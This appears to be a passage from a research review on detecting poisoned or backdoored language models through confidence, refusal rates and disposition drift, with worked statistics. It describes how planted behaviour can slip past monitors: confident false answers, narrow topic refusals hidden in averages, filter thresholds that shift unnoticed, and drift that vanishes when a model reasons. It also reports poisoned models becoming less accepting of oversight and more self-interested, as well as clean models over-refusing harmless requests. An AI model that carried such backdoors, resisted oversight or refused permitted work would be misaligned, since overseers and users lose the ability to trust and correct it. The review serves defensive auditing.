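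Ordinary errors often come with lower confidence too, so lower confidence in a false answer is not in itself a sign of poisoning. In a small audit of biographies in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, mean stated confidence was 0.92 for supported claims and 0.83 for contradicted ones, although only five claims were contradicted. Most of the backdoors that Asad and colleagues tested therefore produced what looked like ordinary mistakes.

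Stated confidence is also a fragile measure because it depends on the model reporting its confidence when asked. The researchers started with twelve backdoored models and excluded six. They excluded four of these at least partly because they could not extract enough confidence reports. The three Mistral models almost always replied with just "True" or "False".

Measured changes in certainty also depend on how the question is worded. In another experiment, Asad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on nearly 22,000 dilemmas, each paired with an unethical answer. They measured both belief, the model's rating of how likely its answer was to be true, and commitment, its rating of how firmly it could defend that answer. On two tests unrelated to the training data, commitment rose by 0.098 and 0.106, while belief changed by no more than 0.002. Among questions the model answered deceptively both before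 and after training, the share of answers with very high commitment rose from 5 to 40 percent on one test and from 8 to 37 percent on the other. Monitoring belief alone would have missed this change.

The increase in commitment matters to users because, in a blind comparison of pairs of deceptive answers, people preferred to follow the one with higher commitment 78 percent of the time. But Asad and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the original, not with a matched control, so some of the increase could come from fine-tuning in general.

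A poisoned model's written answers can also differ from the answers its log-probabilities favour. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. Afterwards the model gave similarly wrong answers to new open questions, but in multiple-choice versions of those questions it still gave the true answer more probability than the false one. This gap between written answers and probabilities widened as the training answers became more wrong, while scores on a general knowledge test fell only slightly.

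Someone who relied on multiple-choice probabilities to monitor the model could have concluded that the training had failed to change it. Asking the same questions in both formats would expose the contradiction. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also found that an internal measure associated with overconfidence rose as the training data became more wrong, and rose more than in models trained on correct answers.

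These experiments don't show that poisoning consistently makes a model more or less confident. Most of the backdoored models that Asad and colleagues tested gave the planted answer fairly confidently, though usually less confidently than they gave correct answers. A monitor that checks for low confidence would often miss these planted answers.

Some research on "poisoning" concerns false documents that a model reads while answering, rather than its training data. In these studies, confidence often stays high as accuracy falls. *When Context Bites* (2026) found that such documents raised the average probability the model assigned to the tokens in its answers. In *Too Fast to Doubt* (2026), models had 36.6 percent accuracy and 76.0 percent mean confidence after false evidence was planted in web pages.

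*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) found that answers with the highest self-rated confidence were strictly correct 91.4 percent of the time with clean documents, but 61.6 percent with tampered ones. The attackers in these studies did not change the model's weights, so the results are weak evidence about poisoned training. But they show that anyone comparing versions of a system that retrieves documents should give every version the same ones.

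### How much clean training changes uncertainty

Ordinary training can change calibration by more than the update in the worked example. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after instruction tuning. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but ECE rose by 13.1 points, compared with 10 in the example. Putting the questions in the format chat products use raised ECE by another 2.7 points. A tester who changed the format between versions could therefore mistake the format's effect for a change in the model.

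Preference training has a similar effect. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, report that pre-trained models are typically well calibrated but become overconfident after training on human preferences. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on harmless facts it already knew also tended to make it overconfident.

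Fine-tuning on clean data can also improve calibration. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 confidence measures on six models and three tasks: translation, question answering and mathematics. Calibration here meant how well confidence ranked better outputs above worse ones, not expected calibration error (ECE). After fine-tuning, calibration worsened in 112 of the 216 combinations (43 of them statistically significant) and improved in 104 (47 significant). The researchers could not predict the direction of the change from the original model.

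Whether fine-tuning led to overconfidence or underconfidence also depended on how confidence was measured. Measures based on token probabilities tended to become overconfident, because fine-tuning raised the probability of most outputs whether or not their quality improved. Measures based on agreement between repeated answers tended towards underconfidence. Two monitors using different measures could therefore show opposite changes after the same clean update. The number of training examples and passes through them also mattered.

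The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, can also affect how reliable a model's stated confidence is. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) asked models to state their confidence from 0 to 100 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In one setting, standard fine-tuning raised the Brier score, which measures the gap between confidence and correctness, by 14.7 points, while a method that adjusted the learning rate raised it by 9.1. A matched control therefore needs the same training settings as the suspect model, as well as the same amount and kind of data.

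Fine-tuning on clean data can also make a model respond "I don't know" less often. *SEAT* (2025) describes models that correctly responded that they lacked information, then invented confident answers after fine-tuning on unrelated facts. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) found that internal readings could still separate questions a model could answer from those it couldn't, even after its responses no longer showed the difference. Training the model to acknowledge what it didn't know substantially restored those responses within 60 steps. A sudden drop in "I don't know" responses may therefore reflect a change in how the model expresses uncertainty rather than a loss of the underlying information.

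Given these results, a general rise in confidence is a poor sign of poisoning. A fall in token confidence would be more unusual, as would a change limited to one subject that the update was not supposed to cover.

### Using calibration to detect tampering

No published study appears to have used calibration to detect a poisoned language model. The closest work, *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025), covers image classifiers and models that make predictions from tables of data. The attacker is the model's owner, who changes the training objective so that the model is less confident about chosen people or inputs but still predicts correctly. The owner can then use that uncertainty as a reason to refuse service.

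An auditor measures calibration on a reference set of examples with known answers, and a cryptographic proof stops the model's owner from reporting false confidence scores. When the researchers lowered an image classifier's confidence on pictures of willows, its accuracy only fell from 83.98 to 83.92 percent, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.066 to 0.182. In the targeted confidence range, the gap between accuracy and confidence was 0.58. The audit compares the gap in each confidence range with a threshold, so the average cannot hide a large gap in one range.

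The overall rise in ECE is surprisingly large. Willows made up 1 percent of the data, and changing the confidence of 1 percent of answers can raise ECE by at most about 0.02. The rest of the rise must have come from changes to other images, or from a test set with a larger share of willows. A more precise attack might raise overall ECE much less.

In a language model, too, poison that affects 10 of 1,000 test questions can raise ECE by no more than about 0.02, close to the 0.015 that chance alone would produce in the earlier example. With 200 questions on the affected subject, a tester could easily see a large change in confidence, but they would first have to know or guess the subject. Rabanser and colleagues found that their audit likewise became less reliable as they removed examples of the affected kind from the reference set.

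They also assume that the model was well calibrated before the tampering, and advise auditors to treat a high calibration error as a reason to investigate, not as proof of an attack. Language models are often poorly calibrated after instruction tuning, so a fixed limit on expected calibration error would flag many clean models. Comparing each new version with the last trusted one, subject by subject, would avoid that problem, but nobody appears to have tested whether this can distinguish poisoned updates from clean ones.

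## Does poisoning change what a model refuses or a safety filter blocks?

Poisoning can make a model answer harmful requests that it used to decline, or decline harmless requests on a subject the attacker chose. Someone who sees refusals rise or fall has to work out whether the model or its filter has changed, and whether the change affects requests in general or only a few.

### Telling a refusal from a block

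The form of a response sometimes shows whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, counts an error message or an empty output as a block by the system, and a written apology as a refusal by the model. It finds apologies by searching the first 20 characters for phrases such as "I cannot". This method can't distinguish a block from a refusal if a provider's filter replaces blocked answers with a stock apology.

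Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *RefusalBench*, which tested 19 models on protein-design requests. Four Claude models refused 2,223 times in total, citing safety policy in 99.8 percent of cases. The researchers took this as a sign that the refusals came from a few standard templates, and attributed them to Anthropic's whole service, including any filters around the model. On a separate set of 15 plainly harmful requests, every Claude refusal was a content-filter block, so the test doesn't show what the models would have done without the filter.

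Whether a model refuses can also depend on how the tester reaches it. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific statement. One model refused in all 15 runs through one interface, but the same version gave a score of 25 every time through the API. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that a provider can also change its safety filters or default settings without changing the model's name. An outside tester should therefore use the same route every time, but even then may not be able to tell which part of the service caused a change.

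### Lost ability or a moved threshold

Suppose a filter used to block 90 percent of harmful requests and now blocks 80 percent. It may have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may separate them as well as before but use a higher threshold, so that it blocks fewer of both. The first fault may require retraining the filter, while the second requires only resetting the threshold. To determine which fault occurred, a tester also needs to know how many harmless requests the filter blocks.

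Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, separates the two. It treats the scores of harmless and harmful requests as two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

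d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)) ÷ 2

Here a hit is a harmful request that the filter blocks, and a false alarm is a harmless request that it blocks. The function z is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. For example, z(0.90) is 1.282 because 90 percent of the area under the standard normal curve lies below 1.282.

If the filter starts with a 90 percent hit rate and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, d' is 1.282 − (−1.645) = 2.93 and c is −(1.282 − 1.645) ÷ 2 = 0.18. The table compares two ways its hit rate could fall to 80 percent.

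| Filter | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity d' | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| After, threshold moved | 80% | 2% | 2.90 | 0.61 |
| After, ability lost | 80% | 11.4% | 2.05 | 0.18 |

In the second row, the criterion has risen but sensitivity has barely changed, so the filter is more lenient but distinguishes harmful inputs from harmless ones about as well as before. In the third row, sensitivity has fallen and the criterion has barely changed, so the filter is worse at making that distinction. The same formulas work for a model's own refusals, although a model has no explicit threshold that anyone can read or reset.

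Changing only a filter's threshold can substantially change how many harmful requests it catches and how many safe ones it flags. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports that its filter caught 78.6 percent of harmful requests when it could flag at most 5 percent of safe ones, and 88.6 percent when the limit was 10 percent. The formula gives a d' of 2.44 in the first case and 2.49 in the second, as expected for a single filter at two thresholds. *Bielik Guard* (2026) describes two released versions of a Polish-language filter that differed only in a corrected threshold for content about crime. The correction cut false alarms from 1.20 to 0.63 percent. Comparing two versions of a filter at the same false-alarm rate removes the effect of the threshold.

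A filter's threshold can also become unsuitable even if nobody changes it. Most filters read text, so updating the language model doesn't affect their scores on a fixed list of requests. The exception is a probe, a small classifier that reads the language model's activations. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with a newer public version. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01 to 15.12 percent.

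The only probe that became more lenient was the one for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which the researchers updated from version 0.1 to 0.2. Its hit rate fell from 73.8 to 36.5 percent, and its false-alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value. Applying the formulas to these figures gives a sensitivity of about 2.96 before the update and 2.92 after, while the criterion rises from about 0.84 to 1.80. AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, fell only from 0.978 to 0.973, and it changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 comparisons. Tracking AUROC alone would therefore have missed the loss of half the probe's hits. The updates were ordinary public releases, and some changed the model's configuration or input format as well as its weights. In the nine comparisons of the first phase, recalculating the threshold from stored harmless prompts returned the false-alarm rate to its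 target.

The system prompt, the standing instruction that a company places before a user's request, acts much like a threshold for a model's own refusals. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts. The average criterion was 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering, and it moved in the same direction in all 13 models. Sensitivity changed by a smaller amount and less consistently. If a company rewrites its system prompt while retraining its model, it could easily blame the training for a change the prompt caused.

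The formulas have two weaknesses. First, they assume that scores form bell curves of equal width, which real scores may not. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of sensitivity for curves of unequal width, as well as AUROC, which makes no assumption about shape. Second, the formulas don't work for a model that refuses every harmful request, because z(1) is infinite. Gupta and Tanwisuth avoid this by adding half a refusal to the count and one request to the total. With that correction, 50 refusals out of 50 give a z of 2.33, while 200 out of 200 give 2.81, so a tester who enlarged the test between versions would see sensitivity rise even if the model hadn't changed.

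### Refusals planted on chosen topics

Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, poisoned models to refuse harmless requests related to one of four targets: men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. With 2 percent of the training data poisoned, Llama2-7B refused 68 percent of requests on the targeted topics. The main experiment poisoned 12 percent. The table lists the clean model's score first in each pair.

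| Model | Refusal on targeted topics | Refusal on other topics | Helpfulness, clean and poisoned (1 to 5) | Safety, clean and poisoned (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 87.75% | 2.63% | 3.45, 3.43 | 95, 93.25 |
| Llama-13B | 89.75% | 2.25% | 3.55, 3.57 | 96.5, 94.75 |
| Llama2-7B | 90.5% | 2% | 4.18, 4.16 | 94, 95 |
| Falcon-7B | 88.25% | 2.38% | 3.37, 3.34 | 91, 89 |

Neither general score would have revealed a problem. The safety score came from 200 harmful prompts, and a model that refuses too much would not be expected to do badly on those.

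An average refusal rate would have done little better. Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmless requests, ten of them on the targeted topic. A clean model that refuses 2 percent of requests would refuse about 20. A poisoned model that refuses 90 percent on the topic and 2 percent elsewhere would refuse about 29. If the two runs vary independently, the difference of nine is only about 1.4 standard errors, so a tester could reasonably attribute it to chance. But on the ten targeted requests alone, refusals rise from almost none to nine.

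Sensitivity (d') measured over the whole test also hides the change. If both models refuse 95 percent of harmful requests on every topic, poisoning lowers overall d' only from 3.70 to 3.54. On the targeted topic, d' falls to 0.36 because the poisoned model refuses harmless requests almost as often as harmful ones.

A safety filter that scores answers for harm would also miss these refusals, because they contain nothing harmful. In some products, the refusal never reaches the user. Al Mamun and colleagues built a system that summarised CVs and then judged the candidates from the summaries. At a poison share of 1 percent, it rejected 27 percent of suitable CVs from graduates of the targeted university, but only 2 percent of the same CVs when they named a different university. The model had refused at the summary stage, so an employer would have seen only what looked like a weak candidate. A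 monitor for such a system has to count refusals at each step or compare final decisions across groups.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that a poisoned safety filter, too, can fail on one narrow class of inputs and look normal elsewhere.

### Splitting the results by topic and user group

The remedy is to report refusals separately for each topic and each group of users, but clean models also refuse unevenly. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 openly available models and found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3 percent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5 percent of those that mentioned Latinos, compared with 8.6 percent overall. An earlier version, Llama-3-8B, declined to respond to a user who had written only that they were proud to be Jewish. Someone who saw only one version of such a model, poisoned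 or clean, couldn't tell a planted bias from an accidental one, so each group's refusal rate needs to be compared with the same group's rate in the reference model.

Test sets also contain a different mix of prompts for each group. If more of the prompts about one group are hostile, a model will refuse more of them for that reason alone. Al Hasan and Biswas adjusted for this and found that it had distorted some groups' refusal rates by up to 1.2 percentage points in Llama-3-8B and 2.2 in Teuken, a European model. Using the same request for every group and changing only the group's name avoids the problem. Al Mamun and colleagues did this with the CVs in their study and with 100 medical questions in which only the patient's ethnicity differed.

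A tester can find some narrow changes without guessing the topic. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes counting the requests in a fixed set whose outcome differs between consecutive versions:

drift = requests with a different outcome ÷ all requests

New and lost refusals can cancel out in a refusal rate, as flips do in an accuracy score, but this measure counts both. The tester can then read the requests whose outcomes changed and look for a common subject. The measure works only for subjects covered by the set of requests, and it misses changes in the content of answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise found a change that a single overall score would have missed, because only a few of the measured tendencies had changed. The study also checked for false positives by comparing two samples from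 the same model.

Splitting the results by topic produces more false alarms. With 100 topics and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each, a clean update will produce about five. Retesting the flagged topics with new prompts reduces that to one false alarm in about four clean updates. The retest needs new prompts because repeating the old ones would also repeat any effect of their particular wording.

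### Why requests near the boundary move first

Borderline requests are the most useful for detecting a small change in what a model refuses, because the model will probably still refuse to give instructions for a bomb and still answer questions about baking. Suppose a model refuses whenever a request's apparent harmfulness, plus some random variation, exceeds a threshold, and an update raises the threshold by 0.3 standard deviations of that variation. The chance of refusal falls from 50 to 38 percent for a request exactly at the old threshold, and from 99.9 to 99.7 percent for one three standard deviations above it. To detect the change with 80 percent probability, a tester would need about 275 answers from each version of the model to requests at the old threshold, or about 8,400 to requests three standard deviations above it.

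Some direct evidence supports this picture. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) altered three models to make them refuse more, and used a classifier to measure how far each request was from the boundary between harmful and harmless. The harmless requests that the altered models began to refuse were closer to the boundary than those they still answered.

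Researchers have built many sets of such requests, mostly to study over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts in ten categories. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) lists three more sets (OKTest, PHTest and FalseReject). It notes that all of these sets test each prompt on its own, so they can miss cases where a harmless rewording turns an answer into a refusal. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduced a set of 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts, with labels on the words likely to provoke a refusal, and a second set of longer conversations.

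The newest sets match their prompts more closely. In each boundary pair in *Safety for Whom?* (2026), both prompts name the same event or institution, but one prompt asks for an explanation and the other for propaganda. *RefusalBench* has 47 groups, each with three versions of one protein-design task. The first version concerns an ordinary human protein, the second a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the third a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. Because the task stays the same within a group, any difference in refusals must come from the target.

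A monitor needs to test both safe and unsafe prompts near the boundary between the two. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 models between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. On OR-Bench, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.3 percent of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 29.7 percent of harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both measures, refusing 40.7 percent of harmless prompts and giving unsafe answers to 11.7 percent of harmful ones.

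The labels in these sets show where researchers think the boundary lies, but a model's actual boundary may be different. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) sorted 300 requests into five levels of harm. Requests labelled borderline were refused only 0.3 percent of the time, while those labelled "likely harmful" were refused 57 percent of the time, so the second group would have made the better early-warning test. A tester should run a large pool of requests through the reference model and keep those it sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.

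With enough samples, it is easy to find requests that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four models 876 harmful prompts, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of prompts received different verdicts in different runs. In Llama 3.1 8B, 89 percent of requests about copyrighted material were unstable by Larsen's measure, and none of the 15 about self-harm were. Gondil found almost no requests with a refusal rate between 40 and 60 percent and concluded that models are rarely undecided, but the study used only about three wordings of each request, and three answers cannot give a rate in that range.

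This instability makes single answers unreliable near the boundary. One answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict 90.3 percent of the time at the highest temperature, compared with 98.7 percent at temperature zero, where the model always chooses the most probable token. Larsen recommends one answer per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. An observer with access to log-probabilities can instead measure the chance that an answer opens with a refusal, which gives a continuous value from one query.

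Testers also need to use the same definition of a refusal for every version. When Gondil stopped counting partial refusals ("I can't do X but can do Y"), the measured accuracy with which Claude and GPT models predicted their own refusals changed by 15 to 32 percentage points. The change was only 0.3 points for a Llama model, which tended to refuse outright or not at all. A model can also fail to refuse without doing harm. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused only 46 percent of harmful requests, but only 2.7 percent of direct attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded. An update that taught a model to redirect people politely could therefore halve its refusal rate without making it more dangerous.

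### Refusals compared across versions

Weidener and colleagues put the same 141 requests to three successive versions of Claude Opus in May 2026, five times each.

| Target of the request | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human protein | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Protein from a dangerous pathogen | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Regulated pathogen or toxin | 100% | 100% | 100% |

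The first two versions were almost identical. Opus 4.7 refused 23 requests that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, 21 of them about ordinary human proteins, and there were no changes in the other direction. A tester who used only the most dangerous targets would have seen no change, and one who used only the middle group would have seen a small one, because the line between what this service answered and what it refused fell among requests that the researchers considered harmless.

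The change also varied by task. Eight of the new refusals were for designing molecules that bind to a protein, and only two were for predicting a protein's structure. Across all four Claude models in the study, refusal rates for human proteins ranged from 10 percent for structure prediction to 100 percent for making proteins more stable, although the stability category contained only three groups of requests.

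Weidener and colleagues conclude that Opus 4.7 had become worse at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, because the gap between refusal rates for the most dangerous targets and for human proteins fell from 0.67 to 0.23. But a stricter refusal threshold could also explain the drop. The earlier versions already refused every request about the most dangerous targets, so a stricter threshold could only add refusals of harmless requests. The gap would then shrink even if the service separated the two kinds of request as well as before.

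The measure also depends on which requests a model should refuse. In the main test, requests involving the most dangerous targets came with a legitimate research purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17 percent of those requests, but 96 percent of the 15 that had no such purpose. Its score is 0.13 if the first group counts as requests it should refuse, and 0.92 if the second group does.

Newer versions of a model may refuse harmful prompts more or less often than older ones. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave 726 harmful prompts to two generations of four model families. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused substantially less often than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, while Qwen's newer model refused more often than its predecessor. Claude's rate of harmful answers rose from under 3 percent to about 19 or 20 percent. The paper's summary gives that rise as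 10 percentage points, which doesn't match these rates, and different people rated the two generations, so the size of the change is uncertain. Some newer models also refuse fewer harmless instructions. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro refused 46.3 and 34.4 percent of harmless instructions, much more than later Gemini models.

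Other model families changed little. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, over-refusal rose from 6.6 to 8.6 percent between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and unsafe answers to harmful prompts stayed below 0.12 percent.

None of these studies reports any poisoning, and harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. *The Moving Target* (2026) found that safety scores for openly available chat models usually vary between releases, with a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points per release. That estimate comes from only four model families, but it suggests that a five-point change in an overall safety score is unremarkable. A jump from 2 to 68 percent on one topic, as in the poisoned Llama2-7B, would still stand out, provided that someone had tested that topic.

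## How much poisoned data does it take before the answers change?

To find the share of poisoned data at which a model's answers change, an experimenter has to raise that share step by step and keep the rest of the training the same. Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University did this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, and also calculated the smallest change that each test could have detected. The share needed to change the answers depended heavily on whether the model reasoned before answering.

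### An experiment with known poison shares

Kaplan fine-tuned two openly available models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 medical questions with answers. The poison was subtly harmful advice from a published dataset, which also contains correct answers to the same questions. Kaplan trained eleven versions of Qwen, with poison shares from 0 to 100 percent, and four versions of Llama. All versions of each model received the same questions and the same amount of training. The version trained only on correct advice was the matched control.

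Most of the test questions have nothing to do with medicine. The self-interest test checks whether the model would decline resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't require. This is a form of response prioritisation, because the model has to rank its task against its own position. The oversight test checks whether the model would accept being stopped or modified. Both tests have 30 questions, each in six paraphrases. A third test counts refusals of 35 harmful requests from the standard benchmark HarmBench, which are not paraphrased.

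Another language model sorted the answers into categories, and only answers that clearly took the desired position counted as aligned. A model that hedged about taking extra resources therefore scored the same as one that accepted them. On a sample of answers that took a clear position, the sorting model's categories matched the reviewers' 96 percent of the time.

Kaplan chose the self-interest and oversight tests after a preliminary run on seven tendencies. There, training entirely on poisoned data lowered the overall score by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but lowered the self-interest score by about 18 points. Picking a test because it showed a large change tends to exaggerate the effect, so Kaplan wrote new questions for the main experiments. The self-interest score fell by 12 points on the new questions.

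### The smallest change a test can detect

Every version answered every question twice, so any difference between its two sets of answers is noise. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points. Kaplan ran this null test on 40 combinations of model and settings, and the 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero in two of them, the number expected by chance.

The minimum detectable drift follows from the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a measured difference. To count as significant at the 5 percent level, a difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true drift were exactly that large, the measured value would fall short half the time. Adding another 0.84 standard errors raises the chance of detection to 80 percent:

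minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

A tester who wants a 90 percent chance of detection has to accept a minimum detectable change that is 16 percent larger, or ask more questions. Halving the minimum takes four times as many questions, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions.

Answers to paraphrases of the same question were correlated, which tripled the variance in some comparisons. In those comparisons, the 360 answers that each version gave to the self-interest test (30 questions, six paraphrases, two samples) were equivalent to only about 120 independent answers. Kaplan therefore calculated the confidence intervals from whole questions instead of individual answers.

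A better scorer would have helped little, because scoring errors accounted for only 2 to 16 percent of the variability. Asking each question more times helps up to a point. In a worked example from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), collecting ten answers per question instead of one cuts the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. If the randomness of individual answers were the only source of noise, the minimum would fall to about 4.2. The remaining noise comes from differences between questions, and a tester can reduce it only by writing more questions.

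The table gives the minimum detectable drift, in percentage points, for three of Kaplan's comparisons.

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning, 75% poison against control | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen without reasoning, 25% poison against control | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama, control against original model | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The self-interest test is most precise for Qwen with reasoning, which gives the aligned answer about 95 percent of the time, because yes-or-no results vary least when nearly all of them are the same. Without reasoning, Qwen gives the aligned answer about 85 percent of the time, and Llama about 63 percent, so their results vary more by chance.

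Across the comparisons Kaplan lists, the smallest drift the refusal test could detect ranged from 11 to 23 points. With 35 requests and no paraphrases, each version gave 70 answers. If a model refuses 79 percent of the time, as the Qwen control did with reasoning on, the smallest detectable drift is about 19 points with 70 independent answers from each version. Detecting a drift of 5 points would take about 170 to 760 requests, depending on the comparison. Finding no significant change in refusals on 35 requests therefore doesn't rule out a large change.

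Rare behaviour is even harder to track. Suppose the rate of some harmful answer rises from 0.4 to 0.9 percent. The number of independent answers needed from each version is:

2.8² × (0.004 × 0.996 + 0.009 × 0.991) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 4,050

Kaplan gives the same figure, about 4,000 answers, and points out that more are needed when the questions are related. If correlation triples the variance, the tester needs about 12,000. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that a model acquires from training on a narrow subject. Its published rates in openly available models are often below 1 percent. One well-known test of it has only eight questions. Asking them thousands of times gives a precise measurement for those eight, but little information about how the model would answer other questions.

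### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, or answer directly. Switching between the two doesn't change its weights, but it greatly changed Kaplan's results. The table shows how many percentage points the share of aligned self-interest answers fell below the matched control. The last two columns show how often Qwen gave harmful answers to 240 medical questions that were not in its training data.

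| Poison share | Fall, Qwen with reasoning | Fall, Qwen without reasoning | Fall, Llama | Harmful medical answers, with reasoning | Harmful medical answers, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | Not tested | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | Not tested | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 | 7% | 54% |

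With reasoning on, no share of poisoned data up to 75 percent produced a detectable drift in self-interest. At 75 percent, the 90 percent confidence interval lies within 3 points of zero, which is evidence that any drift is small. A second model trained on the same data from a different random starting point stayed within about 4 points. But some of these comparisons involved different servers, and readings of the unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so the true limits are a little wider.

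A tester who used only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have passed the model trained on 75 percent poisoned data. With reasoning off, the same model gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often than the control. Llama, which has no reasoning phase, also scored substantially lower at that share. Kaplan trained no Llama versions between 0 and 75 percent, so Llama's threshold could be anywhere in that range.

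Without reasoning, the fall of 4.7 points at a 25 percent share is not distinguishable from zero. If the true fall is that size, a tester would need about 87 questions instead of 30 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The answers on self-interest therefore first changed detectably at a share between 25 and 50 percent without reasoning, and between 75 and 90 percent with it. In both cases, a larger test might have found changes at lower shares.

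At a 25 percent share of poisoned data, the self-interest test was inconclusive, but the medical questions showed a difference. When the model answered them without reasoning, about 19 of the 240 answers were harmful, compared with none from the control. The true number was probably higher, because the automatic scorer recognised only 77 percent of answers already known to be harmful. Someone who knew the poison's subject could therefore have detected it at this share.

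Other experiments also found that the threshold depends on the subject of the data and of the questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and looked for misaligned answers to unrelated questions. These appeared when 25 percent of the health advice in the training data was subtly wrong, but computer code needed a share of 75 percent insecure examples. (An internal feature moved at 5 percent in both cases.)

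*Conditional misalignment* (2026) mixed recipes for poisonous fish with harmless recipes for other food in the training data. At harmful shares of 10, 20 and 30 percent, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers to general questions. When a question mentioned fish or the sea, some answers were misaligned, and misalignment increased with the harmful share. The share at which a model's answers change therefore depends on the question, even for one model and one set of training data.

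The effects were less consistent when Kaplan changed the subject of the poison. Risky financial advice lowered Llama's self-interest score by 41 points compared with prudent advice, a larger drop than the medical poison caused. Qwen with reasoning fell by only 6 points, and the drop was no longer statistically significant once Kaplan excluded answers that took no position. On the oversight test, Qwen's score without reasoning fell by 10 to 20 points when the poisoned share was 75 percent or more, while the results with reasoning were too uncertain to show a clear change.

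### Why the change almost disappears when the model reasons

Kaplan then limited the reasoning to a fixed number of tokens, cutting the model off if necessary and making it answer. The table shows the fall in aligned self-interest answers, compared with a control under the same limit.

| Reasoning limit | Fall at 75% poison | Fall at 100% poison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 39.8 |
| 256 tokens | 4.7 | 20.4 |
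| 1,024 tokens | 1.7 | 15.6 |
| 4,096 tokens | 4.4 | 16.9 |

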